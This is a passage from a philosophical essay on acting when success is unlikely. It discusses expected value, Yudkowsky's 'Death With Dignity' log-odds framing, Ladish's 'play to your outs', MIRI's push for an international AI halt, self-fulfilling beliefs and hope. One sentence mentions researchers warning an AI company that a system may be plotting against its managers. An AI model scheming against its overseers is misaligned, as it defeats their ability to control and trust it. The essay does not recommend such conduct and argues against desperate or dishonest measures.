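| No donation | −100 | +100 |
| Safeguard against disaster | −70 | +100 |
| Sure benefit | −97 | +103 |

Either donation adds 3 in expectation. If we apply squared weights to the outcomes, the safeguard is better because it helps when the world is at its worst. It scores 67.7, and the sure benefit scores 65. If we apply the weights to the difference the donation makes, the sure benefit is better because the safeguard will probably do nothing. The sure benefit is then worth 3, and the safeguard only 0.01 × 30, or 0.3.

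The two attitudes also lead to different choices among Pettigrew's charities. Suppose that each donation has a one-in-100,000 chance of changing whether humanity dies out, and otherwise does nothing. With an exponent of 1.5, aversion to bad outcomes favours the Quiet End Foundation. But if we apply the same weights to the difference a donation makes, a donation to that foundation is worth about −1.5 billion, because it might prevent the long happy future, and one to the Happy Future Fund is worth about −15 million, because it might bring about the miserable one. Someone who weights differences this way would rather save the hundred children than give to either charity, and would rather do nothing than hasten extinction.

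Aversion to making no difference conflicts with Tarsney's view that people should care about how things turn out. It doesn't matter to people threatened by a disaster whether a particular donor can be sure of having helped.

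## Acting when success is unlikely

People who dislike making no difference may want to give up once success looks unlikely, but low odds alone are no reason to stop. What counts is how much an act changes the odds, multiplied by what is at stake, minus the cost. If success is worth V more than failure, an act that raises its probability by d and costs c is worth

d × V − c.

The starting probability doesn't appear in this formula, so raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. If success would save the eight billion people now alive, either change would save 80 million lives in expectation.

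An act can be right even if it will almost certainly fail. Carlsmith (2022) points out in *On expected utility, part 2* that a small chance of success is often a larger chance that depends on something else happening first. Suppose a rescuer has a 10% chance of reaching a flooded town and, once there, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people, which makes a 1% chance overall. Someone already in the town would surely take the 10% chance, even if it meant not saving one person elsewhere. It would be odd for the rescuer to plan to take that chance on arrival and yet think the journey pointless. One commenter adds that in a real emergency it might still be right to save the one person, because a figure like 1% is usually a guess, while near-certainty tends to be based on good evidence.

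Low odds of success matter indirectly if they make the odds harder to change. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Suppose a year's work doubles them.

| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

The same work achieves about 170 times as much when the chance of a good outcome is 50% as when it is 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, the work saves eight million of the eight billion people in expectation, but someone who could work on a different problem might do more good there.

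### "Death With Dignity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which for about two decades worked mainly on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. On 1 April 2022 he published an essay known as "Death With Dignity", in whose title he jokingly announced this as MIRI's new strategy, though his pessimism was sincere. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* collects passages from late 2021 in which he had already used the phrase seriously.

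In 2022, Yudkowsky thought humanity would almost certainly not survive the arrival of AI more capable than people. Nobody had solved alignment, he saw no plan likely to solve it, and he expected that if the most careful companies held back, a less careful one would go ahead perhaps a year later. He wrote of a 0% chance of survival, apparently meaning a number that rounds to zero. His colleagues didn't all agree. Only five MIRI researchers had replied to a survey the year before, and their estimates of the risk from AI ranged from 66% to 98%.

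Yudkowsky worried that people facing such odds would stop trying, since even doubling the chance of survival would take it only "from 0% to 0%". He proposed that they measure their efforts by humanity's log-odds of survival, the logarithm of the odds. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit, so every row of the table above counts as equal progress. He called these units dignity.

Yudkowsky doesn't take dignity to mean accepting death, because giving up wouldn't improve the odds. He thinks it more dignified for researchers to warn an AI company's managers that a system may be plotting against them, even if the managers carry on anyway, than for nobody to look for the signs. He also allows himself some rest. He worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance of survival was near 50%, which is where the table shows effort achieving the most.

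*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains why someone might change their goal in this way. People who think they have no decent chance of reaching a goal often do nothing, even when acting would help a little. They could try to change their psychology, which is hard. They could persuade themselves that success is likely, but a false belief affects other beliefs and leads to bad decisions. Or they could change their goal from surviving to improving the odds of survival, which should distort their choices less.

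### MIRI's position in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and MIRI still think that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would probably be fatal, but they now put most of their effort into preventing anyone from building it. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, from 2021, Yudkowsky said that even much better coordination wouldn't save humanity, because a few major governments couldn't stop somebody else from building the technology within months or years unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

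In 2023, MIRI shifted its main aim to securing an international agreement to halt AI progress. It still considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time, but it saw policymakers taking the danger more seriously after the release of ChatGPT. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky, expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, but write that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a response for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed safely. In May 2026, MIRI (2026) again described catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI using present methods.

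These later statements describe what happens if somebody builds the technology, so they give less information about the overall chance of survival than the 2022 essay did. Suppose superintelligence would kill everyone with a probability of 95% if built, and an agreement has a 30% chance of permanently preventing anyone from building it. Leaving other risks aside, the chance of survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 33.5%, compared with 5% if there is no hope of an agreement.

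### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish replied to the essay in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He accepts the goal of maximising the log-odds of survival, at least for the sake of argument, but finds the phrase "dying with dignity" depressing because it usually refers to terminally ill people who choose to end their lives. He prefers "play to your outs", an expression from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. An "out" is a card that could still win the game for a player who is losing. A player who is far behind should work out which outs remain and play so as to win if one of them turns up, because trying to limit the damage just means losing more slowly.

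Suppose 2 of the 40 cards left in the deck would win. A player who will lose next turn has one draw and a 5% chance of winning, but surviving one more turn would give them a second draw and raise that chance to 9.9%. It makes sense to give up almost anything else for the extra turn, including cards that would be valuable in an even game.

Ladish thinks his strategy is the same as Yudkowsky's and that only the mindset differs. Both want people to face the odds honestly and keep improving them, and both reject betting everything on one unlikely scheme. Yudkowsky advises against getting emotionally attached to survival, whereas Ladish finds that thinking about a wonderful future helps him get up in the morning. He reports that a leading alignment researcher lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say repeatedly that every plan would fail. The best mindset may vary from person to person. Ladish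 is very confident that "dying with dignity" is bad for his own motivation, but he is not as confident that his phrase would suit people in general.

Ladish and Yudkowsky also differ in substance over how far people should organise their work around particular routes to success. Ladish wants them to look for outs, such as a promising approach to alignment or a policy that buys time, and play to them. Yudkowsky puts more weight on being ready for a surprise that nobody can specify in advance. Commenters on Ladish's post object that nobody knows all of humanity's outs the way card players know their deck, so someone who sacrifices everything for the one out they can see may destroy others they haven't noticed. If one of the outs is that things turn out less bad than expected, ordinary sensible play may be better than a gamble. Another commenter doubts that the advice works for a large group,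 because a hundred people each playing to a different out could get in one another's way.

Ladish answers that a person who knows of no outs should start by searching for them, and he says he doesn't know of any himself. With that amendment, his advice is hard to tell apart from Yudkowsky's. It would differ only for people who had found an out and were confident it was real.

One commenter defends "dignity" as a practical way to compare plans. When every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at 0%, people can't rank plans by their odds, but they may still be able to tell which is more dignified. This helps only if the plans they judge more dignified really do have better odds, and nobody has checked whether they do.

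### Log-odds as a goal

Log-odds are a natural scale for tracking progress because they measure how much evidence it would take to move from one probability to another, and they keep small probabilities from all looking like zero. They also suit problems in which several things must go wrong together. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) shows that if extinction requires every one of several safeguards to fail, and is unlikely overall, its log-odds are roughly the sum of the logarithms of the safeguards' failure probabilities. For example, if three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the risk is 0.1%. Even people who disagree about the total risk can agree that halving any one safeguard's failure rate lowers the log-odds of extinction by about one bit.

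That post makes no good case for treating log-odds as something to minimise, as its author admits. A choice between two acts shows the danger of using log-odds as a goal. Act A gives a 2% chance of success. Act B gives either a 10% or a 0.01% chance, with equal probability. The log-odds here use natural logarithms, so one bit is about 0.69.

| | Better case | Worse case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
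| Act A, probability of success | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Act B, probability of success | 10% | 0.01% | About 5% |
| Act A, log-odds | −3.9 | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| Act B, log-odds | −2.2 | −9.2 | −5.7 |

If people in a thousand worlds took act B, about 50 of those worlds would succeed, compared with 20 if they all took act A. Yet A has the higher expected log-odds. The fall from 2% to 0.01% is less than two percentage points, but on the logarithmic scale it outweighs the rise from 2% to 10%.

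The conflict arises only if we calculate the log-odds for each case separately and then average them, as we would if we awarded points for each result and tried to maximise the total. Before anyone knows which case holds, act B has a 5% chance of success. The log-odds of 5% are −2.9, which is better than A's −3.9. For a single decision, then, maximising the log-odds of the overall probability is the same as maximising that probability.

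A person who collected points this way would sometimes refuse free information. Suppose they have chosen act B and can run a test that reveals whether the chance of success is 10% or 0.01%. Their score is −2.9 without the test, but they expect it to fall to −5.7 if they run it, even though the test can't reduce the chance of success and might help them decide where to work next.

Maximising the expected log-odds of success also makes people too cautious at low odds and too bold at high ones. A gamble that is equally likely to make the chance of success 90% or 99.99% has higher expected log-odds than a certain 98% chance, although it lowers the overall chance of success to about 95%. If an act carries any risk of making success strictly impossible, its expected log-odds are minus infinity, however much good it would probably do.

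Replacing survival with dignity as the goal can therefore do more harm than *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* suggests. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay proposed that people maximise the probability of survival when planning for the long run and use log-odds for encouragement. This works as long as they go back to probabilities whenever the two measures disagree.

Yudkowsky's units also count only survival, so an act that turned likely extinction into a likely future of misery would earn dignity points.

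### Planning for winnable worlds

Ranking projects by their expected gain in log-odds can also send effort to the wrong place. Suppose we give equal credence to a hard world, where the chance of success is 0.01%, and an easier one, where it is 30%. One project would raise the chance in the hard world to 0.1%, and another would raise the chance in the easier world to 50%. Neither would have any effect in the other world. The first project has the higher expected gain in log-odds, at 1.7 bits against 0.6, but it adds less than 0.05 percentage points to the overall chance of success, while the second adds 10.

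This is why many people plan for the worlds in which their effort matters. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a problem is so hard that nothing we do will help. In the remaining 10% of cases, plan P adds eight percentage points to the chance of success and plan Q adds five. We can choose P over Q without considering the hopeless cases, because the plans don't differ there. But we have to include those cases when we compare P with other uses of our time, because P then adds only 0.8 percentage points to the overall chance of success.

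Yudkowsky warns that people rarely stop at one such assumption. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they say that they are doomed if it's true, so they may as well assume it's false. If they make three independent assumptions, each 20% likely, the chance that all three hold is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. A plan that would add 50 points if all three held adds only 0.4 points on average. A measure that added one point whatever happened would be more than twice as good. If the plan also used up money or goodwill worth half a point in the other 99.2% of cases, it would do more harm than good on average.

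He adds that if there were a sound argument for staking everything on an unlikely assumption, a person could use it only once. Expected value reasoning has no such limit, as long as the planner keeps multiplying the probabilities of the assumptions. His observation that people don't keep count of their assumptions is more persuasive, because after making three they may still feel they are planning for a world with a 20% chance of being real.

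Ladish distinguishes comfortable assumptions from things that must go right for anyone to succeed. If survival requires three independent developments, each 20% likely, the chance of survival is 0.8%, and someone who raises one of those probabilities to 40% doubles that chance. That person doesn't have to believe that the other two developments will happen, because if either doesn't, no other work would have saved the world either.

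An assumption that only one person's plan needs is different, because it can lead that person to ignore situations where success is still possible. Suppose a researcher has a method that needs thirty years of work, and so assumes that nobody will build dangerous AI before then. If someone builds it in five years, the method will be useless, but quicker work might have helped.

One reader compares this mistake to that of an inventor who devotes a career to building a time machine because the benefits would be immense. As evidence against time travel builds up, the stakes seem too high to quit, so every new plan has to assume time travel is possible. The inventor would do better to lower their ambitions and build something that could exist.

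Yudkowsky's further objection is that success, if it comes at all, would come from a surprise that makes the problem easier, not from a clever scheme that happened to work. He expects it to go to people who had seen their situation accurately and had the skills and resources to use the surprise. In late 2021 he put the chance of being saved in this way below 10%, largely because humanity seemed unprepared to use such a surprise. He also expects most surprises to be bad, just as an engineer who misunderstands rockets is more likely to see one explode than reach its target on half the fuel.

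For this reason Yudkowsky discounts schemes heavily. He writes that if a plan in an untested field seems to have a 40% chance of working, its real chance is 0%, and that even a plan that seems certain to work may have only a 50% chance. Lowering the estimates is reasonable, since people tend to overlook ways for a plan to fail, but how far to lower them is much less certain. Yudkowsky supports his figures by comparison with rocketry and computer security, without a record of how often such plans have worked. Someone who had already allowed for unforeseen problems would also be discounting twice.

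### Desperate measures

The formula at the start of this section appears to imply that people should be willing to lie, steal or use violence to prevent extinction. An act that raised the chance of saving eight billion people by 0.01 percentage points would be worth 800,000 lives, which outweighs the harm done by almost any single crime.

Yudkowsky rejects this conclusion, mainly because he thinks such acts would lower the chance of survival. His example is a lie told to keep people calm and attract supporters. If good people lie when the stakes are high, nobody can trust what they say, and they lose the ability to work together. If an unexpected opportunity then appeared, they would have to persuade the people they had deceived. Suppose the chance of survival is 2%, and a lie has a 5% chance of raising it to 4% and a 50% chance of being exposed and lowering it to 1%. On average, the lie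 lowers the chance of survival by 0.4 percentage points (0.05 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.4).

His second reason is that desperate people consider many schemes, and the one that finally convinces them may be the one whose flaws they are worst at seeing. Suppose only one in a thousand drastic schemes would help, and a careful person always recognises the good one but also approves 5% of the bad ones. They would approve about 50 bad schemes for each good one, so a scheme they approved would have only about a 2% chance of helping. Someone who knows this about themselves has reason to follow ordinary moral rules even when breaking them seems justified.

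Yudkowsky thinks some people shouldn't reason about consequences in this way at all. When they are told to rob a bank and give the money to the poor, they count the help to the poor but forget the damage to trust, the chance of arrest and the harm to their cause. They then conclude that caring about consequences means robbing the bank. He advises them to rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

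Ladish agrees that most violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work. A commenter worries that his framing could still encourage them, because doing enormous damage is much easier than solving the problem, and a few people who had convinced themselves there was no other way could do it. Ladish replies that people drawn to such plans tend to carry them out badly, and cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The example offers limited reassurance, because that attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

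Yudkowsky also asks why anyone should break their moral rules if the world is going to end anyway. As an argument about expected value, this is weak. If low odds don't justify giving up honest work, they don't by themselves justify refusing dishonest work that would improve the odds by the same amount.

The argument works better if moral rules can give way in an emergency, but only when breaking them is likely enough to prevent something terrible. Many people hold this view. Most people would lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, but far fewer would frame an innocent person for a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a war. On this view, someone who thinks nothing is likely to save the world has no excuse for breaking the rules. Someone who puts the chance of survival near 50%, and thinks a single lie could decide it, can't use this argument and has to rely instead on the harm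 that lying does to trust, or on a rule that allows no exceptions.

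## Whether it can be rational to believe that winning is impossible

If success is impossible, no act can make it more likely, so even a small effort is wasted unless it does some other good. Believing this gives someone a reason to stop trying, which poor odds alone do not. But people call many situations impossible, and effort is pointless in only some of them.

### Kinds of impossibility

Something is logically impossible if it contradicts itself or the rules that define it. A chess player with only a king left can't win, because a lone king can never give checkmate. No discovery could change this while the rules of chess stay the same.

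Something is physically impossible if the laws of nature rule it out. A perpetual motion machine that did useful work forever without fuel would violate the conservation of energy, even though we can describe it without contradicting ourselves. Our confidence that nobody can build one depends on the evidence for that law.

Other things are impossible only with our present means. In 1910, doctors couldn't keep a child with type 1 diabetes alive for more than a few years. No law of nature prevented it, and insulin made it routine after 1922. This distinction made no difference to a patient in 1910, but it mattered a great deal to a researcher deciding what to work on.

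A long-shot cure that works for 2% of patients is merely unlikely to succeed. Anyone who calls it impossible is treating 2% as 0.

A lost chess endgame can involve several of these at once. Suppose a player has only a king against a king and queen. The rules prevent the player from winning, and an opponent who makes no mistakes can nearly always force checkmate. But the opponent might blunder into stalemate, which is a draw. The chance of this is tiny against a grandmaster but might be 20% against a tired beginner. So even if the player is right that the position is lost, resigning may be a mistake because it gives up the chance of a draw.

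In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that "impossible" rarely refers to a strict proof about something we understand well. People usually mean that they can't see how to do something, and they may change their minds after studying it for a year or five. He is sure that building a friendly AI isn't truly impossible, but not that it's possible for humans or for him in particular. The 0% chance of survival in his later "Death With Dignity" essay was likewise a forecast of what people would manage to do and didn't rest on any law of logic or physics.

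### Credence 0 and outright belief

A credence of 0 means certainty that something is false, as 3:16's *Pascal's Wager* explains. Bayesians think people should revise their credences by the rules of probability, and many of them say that nobody should give credence 0 to anything that could be true, mainly because no evidence could ever raise it. Suppose an inspector thinks a perpetual motion machine has a one-in-a-million chance of working. The machine then passes a series of independent tests, each of which it is ten times as likely to pass if it works as if it is a fraud. After six tests the odds that it works are about even, and after nine they are about 1,000 to 1 in its favour. An inspector who started at 0 would still be at 0 after a million tests.

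Betting provides another reason not to have credence 0 in a claim. By expected value, someone with that credence should bet everything they own that the claim is false, even if they could win only a penny.

Some people don't accept the rule, because it is hard to apply to infinite cases. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, it could land heads every time, but the standard probability of this is 0. This exception has little bearing on whether a cure or a plan could work.

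We can believe that something is impossible without giving it a credence of 0. Jackson (2019), in *Belief and Credence*, defends the view that outright belief, or taking something to be so, is a different attitude from credence. A patent examiner can believe outright that perpetual motion machines are impossible while still assigning a one-in-a-trillion chance to being wrong. Because of this belief, she can reject each new design without reconsidering whether such machines are possible.

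A very high credence doesn't seem to be enough for outright belief, though. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of ten million should be 99.99999% sure of losing. Many philosophers think this person still shouldn't believe outright that the ticket will lose, since nothing they know rules out its winning. Yet the same person can reasonably believe a football score they read in the newspaper, even though newspapers print wrong scores more often than once in ten million.

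By this standard, the examiner's belief is justified because a well-tested law rules the machine out. A patient whose drug works 2% of the time can justifiably believe that it probably won't help, but not that it can't help. Someone who thinks humanity is doomed only because they can't find a plan that would work is closer to the patient than to the examiner.

Even a justified belief may be too risky to act on as if it were certain. Marxen's *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* adapts an example from the philosopher Jessica Brown about Liz, whose parents have told her that she was born in England. It is rational for Liz to believe them, but not to bet her home against $1 that they are right. If the home is worth $300,000, the bet is worth taking only if the chance that they are wrong is below about one in 300,000.

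Similarly, suppose someone has good grounds for believing that nothing can save humanity, with a one-in-a-million chance of being mistaken. If they are mistaken, their work would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. With eight billion lives at stake, the work saves 80 lives in expectation. That is a good reason to continue, unless they also ignore probabilities that small.

### Whether rationality means winning

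One argument against ever accepting defeat runs as follows:

1. Rationality means winning.
2. Someone who accepts defeat doesn't win.
3. So a rational agent never accepts defeat.

The first premise comes from Yudkowsky's slogan that "rationalists should win", which he introduced in connection with Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a very accurate predictor lets someone take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Many decision theorists recommend taking both boxes because the contents are already fixed. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, while those who take both receive $11,000.

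Yudkowsky objected to calling the second group rational and blaming the predictor for their poverty. He meant that people who lose systematically should question their method instead of praising their own reasoning. His claim is about which methods do best, but the second premise is about reaching a particular goal. If rational agents always reached their goals, one rational chess player could never lose to another.

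Agents control their attempts but not the results. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a one-in-ten-million chance of winning $10 million, so its expected value is $1. The richest people in a poor town may all be lottery winners, but their neighbours who cared only about money made the better choice by not buying tickets.

Minimising a loss can also be the best choice. Suppose a poker player must pay $50 to stay in a hand, with a 5% chance of winning the $200 already in the pot. Staying in loses $37.50 on average (0.05 × 200 − 0.95 × 50), while folding costs nothing more, so the rational player folds even though this guarantees losing the hand.

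In "The Will to Believe", which appears in *Unit 2* of an Oklahoma State University textbook, the philosopher William James imagines an invitation to join the explorer Nansen's expedition to the North Pole. He writes that someone who refuses a unique opportunity loses the prize as surely as someone who tries and fails. He is right that both lose the prize, but the person who stays at home avoids the expense, the years away and the risk of frostbite.

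*Rationality is not (exactly) Winning* defines rationality more narrowly, as the study and skill of finding ways of thinking that lead to better beliefs and decisions. People can also win by copying their neighbours and working hard, and someone who spends years learning to reason better may never gain enough to make up for the time. Results are also a slow and noisy guide to how well a person reasons. Clifton and DiGiovanni's *Winning isn't enough* reaches the related conclusion that success can't settle what to believe.

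### "Shut up and do the impossible!"

Yudkowsky's essay gives advice on how to work on a problem that looks impossible, although its title makes it sound as if he thinks people can avoid any defeat. He thinks people who set out to try will settle for less than people who set out to succeed. Those who set out to try brainstorm for a few minutes, reject every idea and stop, satisfied that they made an effort. He tells them to aim at the solution itself.

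He doesn't tell them to expect success. People who talked themselves into a high estimate of their chances would still lose, perhaps after working less hard because they assumed the world was fair. He wants them to keep the reasons for failure in mind, because people who forget why a problem is hard are quick to accept a bad solution. But he also thinks that people who believe they will fail won't hold themselves to a high enough standard. So he asks them to intend to win without expecting either victory or defeat.

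He even suggests they might be justified in not giving a probability, because it would depend so heavily on their own choices and on things nobody knows. He warns them that they can lose and that losing will hurt, and he advises them to save this approach for very special occasions.

This is good advice when "impossible" means that nobody has found a way yet, but bad advice for the inventor of a perpetual motion machine, who could follow it for a lifetime without succeeding. Yudkowsky remarks that people who can state exactly why something is impossible are often close to solving it, which suggests telling the two cases apart by asking for the exact reason. A diabetes researcher in 1910 could have answered that nobody had extracted the substance that patients lacked, which further work could fix. The inventor would have to answer that the energy must come from nowhere, which further work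 can't change.

His claim that pessimists don't try hard enough is weaker. It may be true of many people, but a surgeon can operate with full care on a patient she expects to die.

### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

A better reason not to believe in defeat is that the belief might cause it. James, quoted in Lee's *Self-Verifying Beliefs* (1999), gives the example of a climber in the Alps who can escape from a dangerous position only by a terrible leap, and who has no evidence that he can make it. If he is confident, he will keep his nerve and succeed, but if he doubts himself, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, jump in despair and fall.

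James concludes that the climber should believe he will succeed. He limits this advice to outcomes that depend partly on the believer, since confidence can't change the past or the movements of the stars.

Suppose the chance of a successful leap is 0.6 for anyone whose confidence is at least 0.3, and 0 for everyone else.

| Climber's confidence | Chance of success | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
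| 0 | 0 | Exactly |
| 0.2 | 0 | Too confident |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Not confident enough |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Exactly |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | Too confident |

If a climber's confidence determines his chance of success, he is right if he is sure he will fall, and also right if he gives himself a 0.6 chance of succeeding. This is a problem for evidentialism, the view that we may believe all and only what fits our evidence. Tal and Silva explain in *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact* that we seem to have no reason to prefer one self-fulfilling belief to another.

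Caring about accuracy doesn't justify the climber's hope either. A common measure of inaccuracy is the square of the distance between a person's confidence and the truth, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The climber with confidence 0 scores a perfect 0, because he is certain to fall. The one with confidence 0.6 scores 0.16 if he succeeds and 0.36 if he falls, or 0.24 on average. Someone who cared only about accuracy would therefore choose despair, and the climber's reason to choose 0.6 is that he wants to live.

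That wish justifies a confidence of 0.6 because someone that confident really does have a 0.6 chance. Raising his confidence to 0.9 isn't justified, since it wouldn't improve his chance any further and can lead to worse decisions. If a rescue party has a 0.8 chance of reaching him in time, he should wait, but if he were 0.9 confident of making the jump, he would jump.

It would also be wishful thinking to expect confidence to help with things it can't change. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the ledge on the other side will crumble however well he jumps. His chance of success is then at most 30%, which is just high enough to justify the confidence he needs. If the chance of crumbling is 75%, a confident climber succeeds only 15% of the time. A climber who was 15% confident would have no chance, so he can survive only by being more confident than the facts justify. This gives him a practical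 reason for wishful thinking, but his belief would still be inaccurate.

The climber also has to reach the right level of confidence. Suppose he is nervous and has only a 10% chance of working up his courage. His overall chance of success is then 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. Marxen argues against the view that people may rationally believe something improbable just because it would probably be true if they believed it. His main premise is that if it is rational to believe something, it is rational to act as if that thing is probably true.

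Suppose somebody offers the nervous climber an even bet on his success, and taking it wouldn't affect his confidence. If he bet while still nervous, he would lose an average of 88 cents per dollar. Once his confidence reached 0.6, he would gain an average of 20 cents per dollar on the same bet. So James may be right that the climber should try to become confident, and Marxen may also be right that his evidence doesn't yet support a belief in success.

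In Marxen's own example of pessimism, Friedrich's records show that only 5% of his workdays are terrible. If he firmly believed that today would be terrible, he would become depressed and the belief would be 99% likely to be true. If he rejects the belief, he is 96% likely to be right. A theory that ranks beliefs by expected accuracy therefore implies that he should believe today will be terrible. By Marxen's premise, he should then also cancel tomorrow's lunch with his in-laws to see his therapist. But there is only a 5% chance that he will need to see the therapist, so Marxen concludes that a belief isn't rational merely because having it would make it true.

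Many philosophers disagree with Marxen, including James Joyce, who thinks wishful thinking can be legitimate when a belief helps to make itself true. Another objection to this view is that if we may believe a claim, we should also be allowed to believe any weaker claim that follows from it. The belief "I will clear the gap" might give the climber courage, but "either I will clear the gap or a helicopter will come" might not, in which case the weaker claim would probably be false even if he believed it. *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* defends such beliefs as rational against this kind of objection.

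Confidence in winning can also make winning less likely. Suppose a party has a 0.7 chance of winning an election if its supporters' confidence is below 0.5, but only a 0.3 chance otherwise, because confident supporters stay at home. No level of confidence would then be accurate, because if supporters think the chance is 0.7, it falls to 0.3, and if they think it is 0.3, it rises to 0.7.

One person's confidence usually has almost no effect on the outcome of a large shared effort, so a party's supporter should estimate its chances from what the other supporters will probably do. For the same reason, James's argument does little to justify an ordinary person's confidence that humanity will survive or have a good future.

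### Resolving to do something difficult

Suppose a smoker decides to quit, knowing that 90% of people like her who make this decision start smoking again. In *Belief and Difficult Action*, Marušić asks whether she should believe that she will quit. Believing this goes against her evidence, but he thinks that if she expects to fail, her decision isn't serious, just as a promise isn't sincere when the person making it doesn't expect to keep it. He concludes that she should believe she will quit, against the evidence, and he considers such cases the best counterexamples to evidentialism.

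In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić explains how a smoker could reasonably believe that she will quit, despite evidence of a substantial risk that she will fail. When it is up to us whether to do something, our reasons for doing it can be grounds for concluding that we will. The smoker's belief is part of how she gets herself to quit, so it isn't meant to reflect a fact that is independent of her. But given the evidence, she may not know that she will quit, even if she rationally believes it.

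In an interview, 3:AM's *Evidence Agency and Bad Faith*, Marušić rejects the simpler answer that the smoker should promise only to try. *Promising to Try* (2015), a reply to his work, quotes his questions about someone who promises to try to wait for another person. He asks how they could keep this promise without actually waiting, and whether the other person should expect them to wait. A promise to try can be made less vague by specifying the effort. The smoker could promise to throw away her cigarettes and go to a support group every week, and have good evidence that she will do both.

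Marušić's argument is about what people themselves will do. It doesn't extend to results that depend on nature or on other people. A medical researcher can seriously resolve to keep looking for a cure without believing that she will find one.

### Grit and giving up

People often quit because they lose confidence that more effort will bring success. Morton and Paul argue in *Grit* that perseverance therefore requires more than willpower. It often requires what they call epistemic resilience, which lets people stay confident of success after setbacks that are evidence against it. They think this resilience can be rational to some extent.

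Suppose a novelist thinks there is a 50% chance that her book is publishable and that, if it is, each publisher has a 10% chance of accepting it. After twenty rejections, she should put the chance that it is publishable at about 11%. If each publisher instead has only a 5% chance of accepting a publishable book, she should put it at 26%. If the evidence doesn't tell her which acceptance rate is right, she can reasonably stay close to 26%. After a hundred rejections, the chance that the book is publishable is less than 1% at either rate, so resilience no longer justifies optimism.

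Morton and Paul add that resilience may not be rational for people who face severe poverty or oppression. A novelist with savings might lose a few years by persisting too long, while one who is behind with the rent might lose her home.

*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that they don't explain how reasoning before a commitment fits with reasoning after it. If the novelist were still deciding whether to keep submitting her book, twenty rejections might persuade her to stop. If she had already committed to submitting it, the same rejections might leave her hopeful, even though a commitment isn't evidence that the book is good.

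Giving up can also be useful. *Giving Up* argues that people who try something, fail and abandon it learn about their abilities, passions and which goals suit them in ways they couldn't through reflection alone. For example, a novelist who gives up might discover that she is a better editor than writer.

### Trying what one believes impossible

Some philosophers think we can't try to do what we believe is impossible. On their view, to try to do something is to choose an act as a means of achieving it, and we can't choose a means if we think nothing will work.

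An apparent counterexample is a woman who is sure she can't lift a car, but tries with all her strength because a friend will pay her $100 for the attempt. Defenders of the first view can reply that she is only trying to pull upwards as hard as she can, which she knows is possible. It is hard to say who is right, because her movements fit both descriptions.

The difference between credence and outright belief makes the question less important in practice. A doctor may believe outright that nothing can save a patient, but still think that one drug has a 0.1% chance of working and another has a 0.01% chance. She can try the first because it is more likely to work. She would have no way to choose between the drugs only if she gave each a credence of exactly 0.

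### Hope without inflated odds

Hope lets people persist without believing that success is likely. On the standard theory, to hope for something is to want it and believe that it is possible. But two patients can both want a treatment to work and agree that it has a 2% chance of working, while one hopes and the other despairs. Philosophers have therefore looked for what else hope requires.

*Should We Give Up Hope When All Hope Seems Lost?* compares several proposals. Luc Bovens adds that the hopeful person spends time picturing what success would be like. Adrienne Martin thinks that hopeful people treat their desire and the chance of success as good reasons to imagine the outcome, look forward to it and even rely on it, provided they have a backup plan. Andrew Chignell thinks that hopeful and despairing patients can both see a cure as possible but unlikely, but the hopeful patient focuses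 on its being possible and the despairing one on its being unlikely. None of these accounts requires the hopeful patient to raise the estimate above 2%.

Philip Pettit describes a stronger kind of hope, in which people act as if success had a good chance even though they don't believe it does, much as a cautious builder might budget as if a job will cost more than she expects. This can keep them from losing heart at every piece of bad news. But they may make the same assumption where the real odds matter. A patient who acts as if recovery is likely might never write a will. Martin's requirement of a backup plan helps prevent this.

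One could also answer Marušić by appealing to hope. The smoker could decide to quit while only hoping to succeed, so she wouldn't have to believe anything against her evidence. This works only if Marušić is wrong that a serious decision requires a belief in success. And if she has promised her family that she will quit, they may want more from her than hope.

Hope that ignores evidence can do harm. The philosopher Victoria McGeer uses two characters from George Eliot's *Middlemarch* to illustrate how hope can go wrong. Fred Vincy depends too much on his family and despairs too soon when his hopes are disappointed. Nicholas Bulstrode forces his plans through despite every warning and despairs when they collapse. McGeer recommends staying open to other people, and Bert Musschenga recommends checking our estimates against those of experts.

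*Should We Give Up Hope When All Hope Seems Lost?* argues that it is sometimes rational to shut out further evidence, because the time and energy saved can go into trying to succeed. Its example is Joanne, who has advanced cancer and a slim chance of recovery if she continues treatment. Every future she wants involves recovering, so she supposedly has nothing to lose by holding on to hope.

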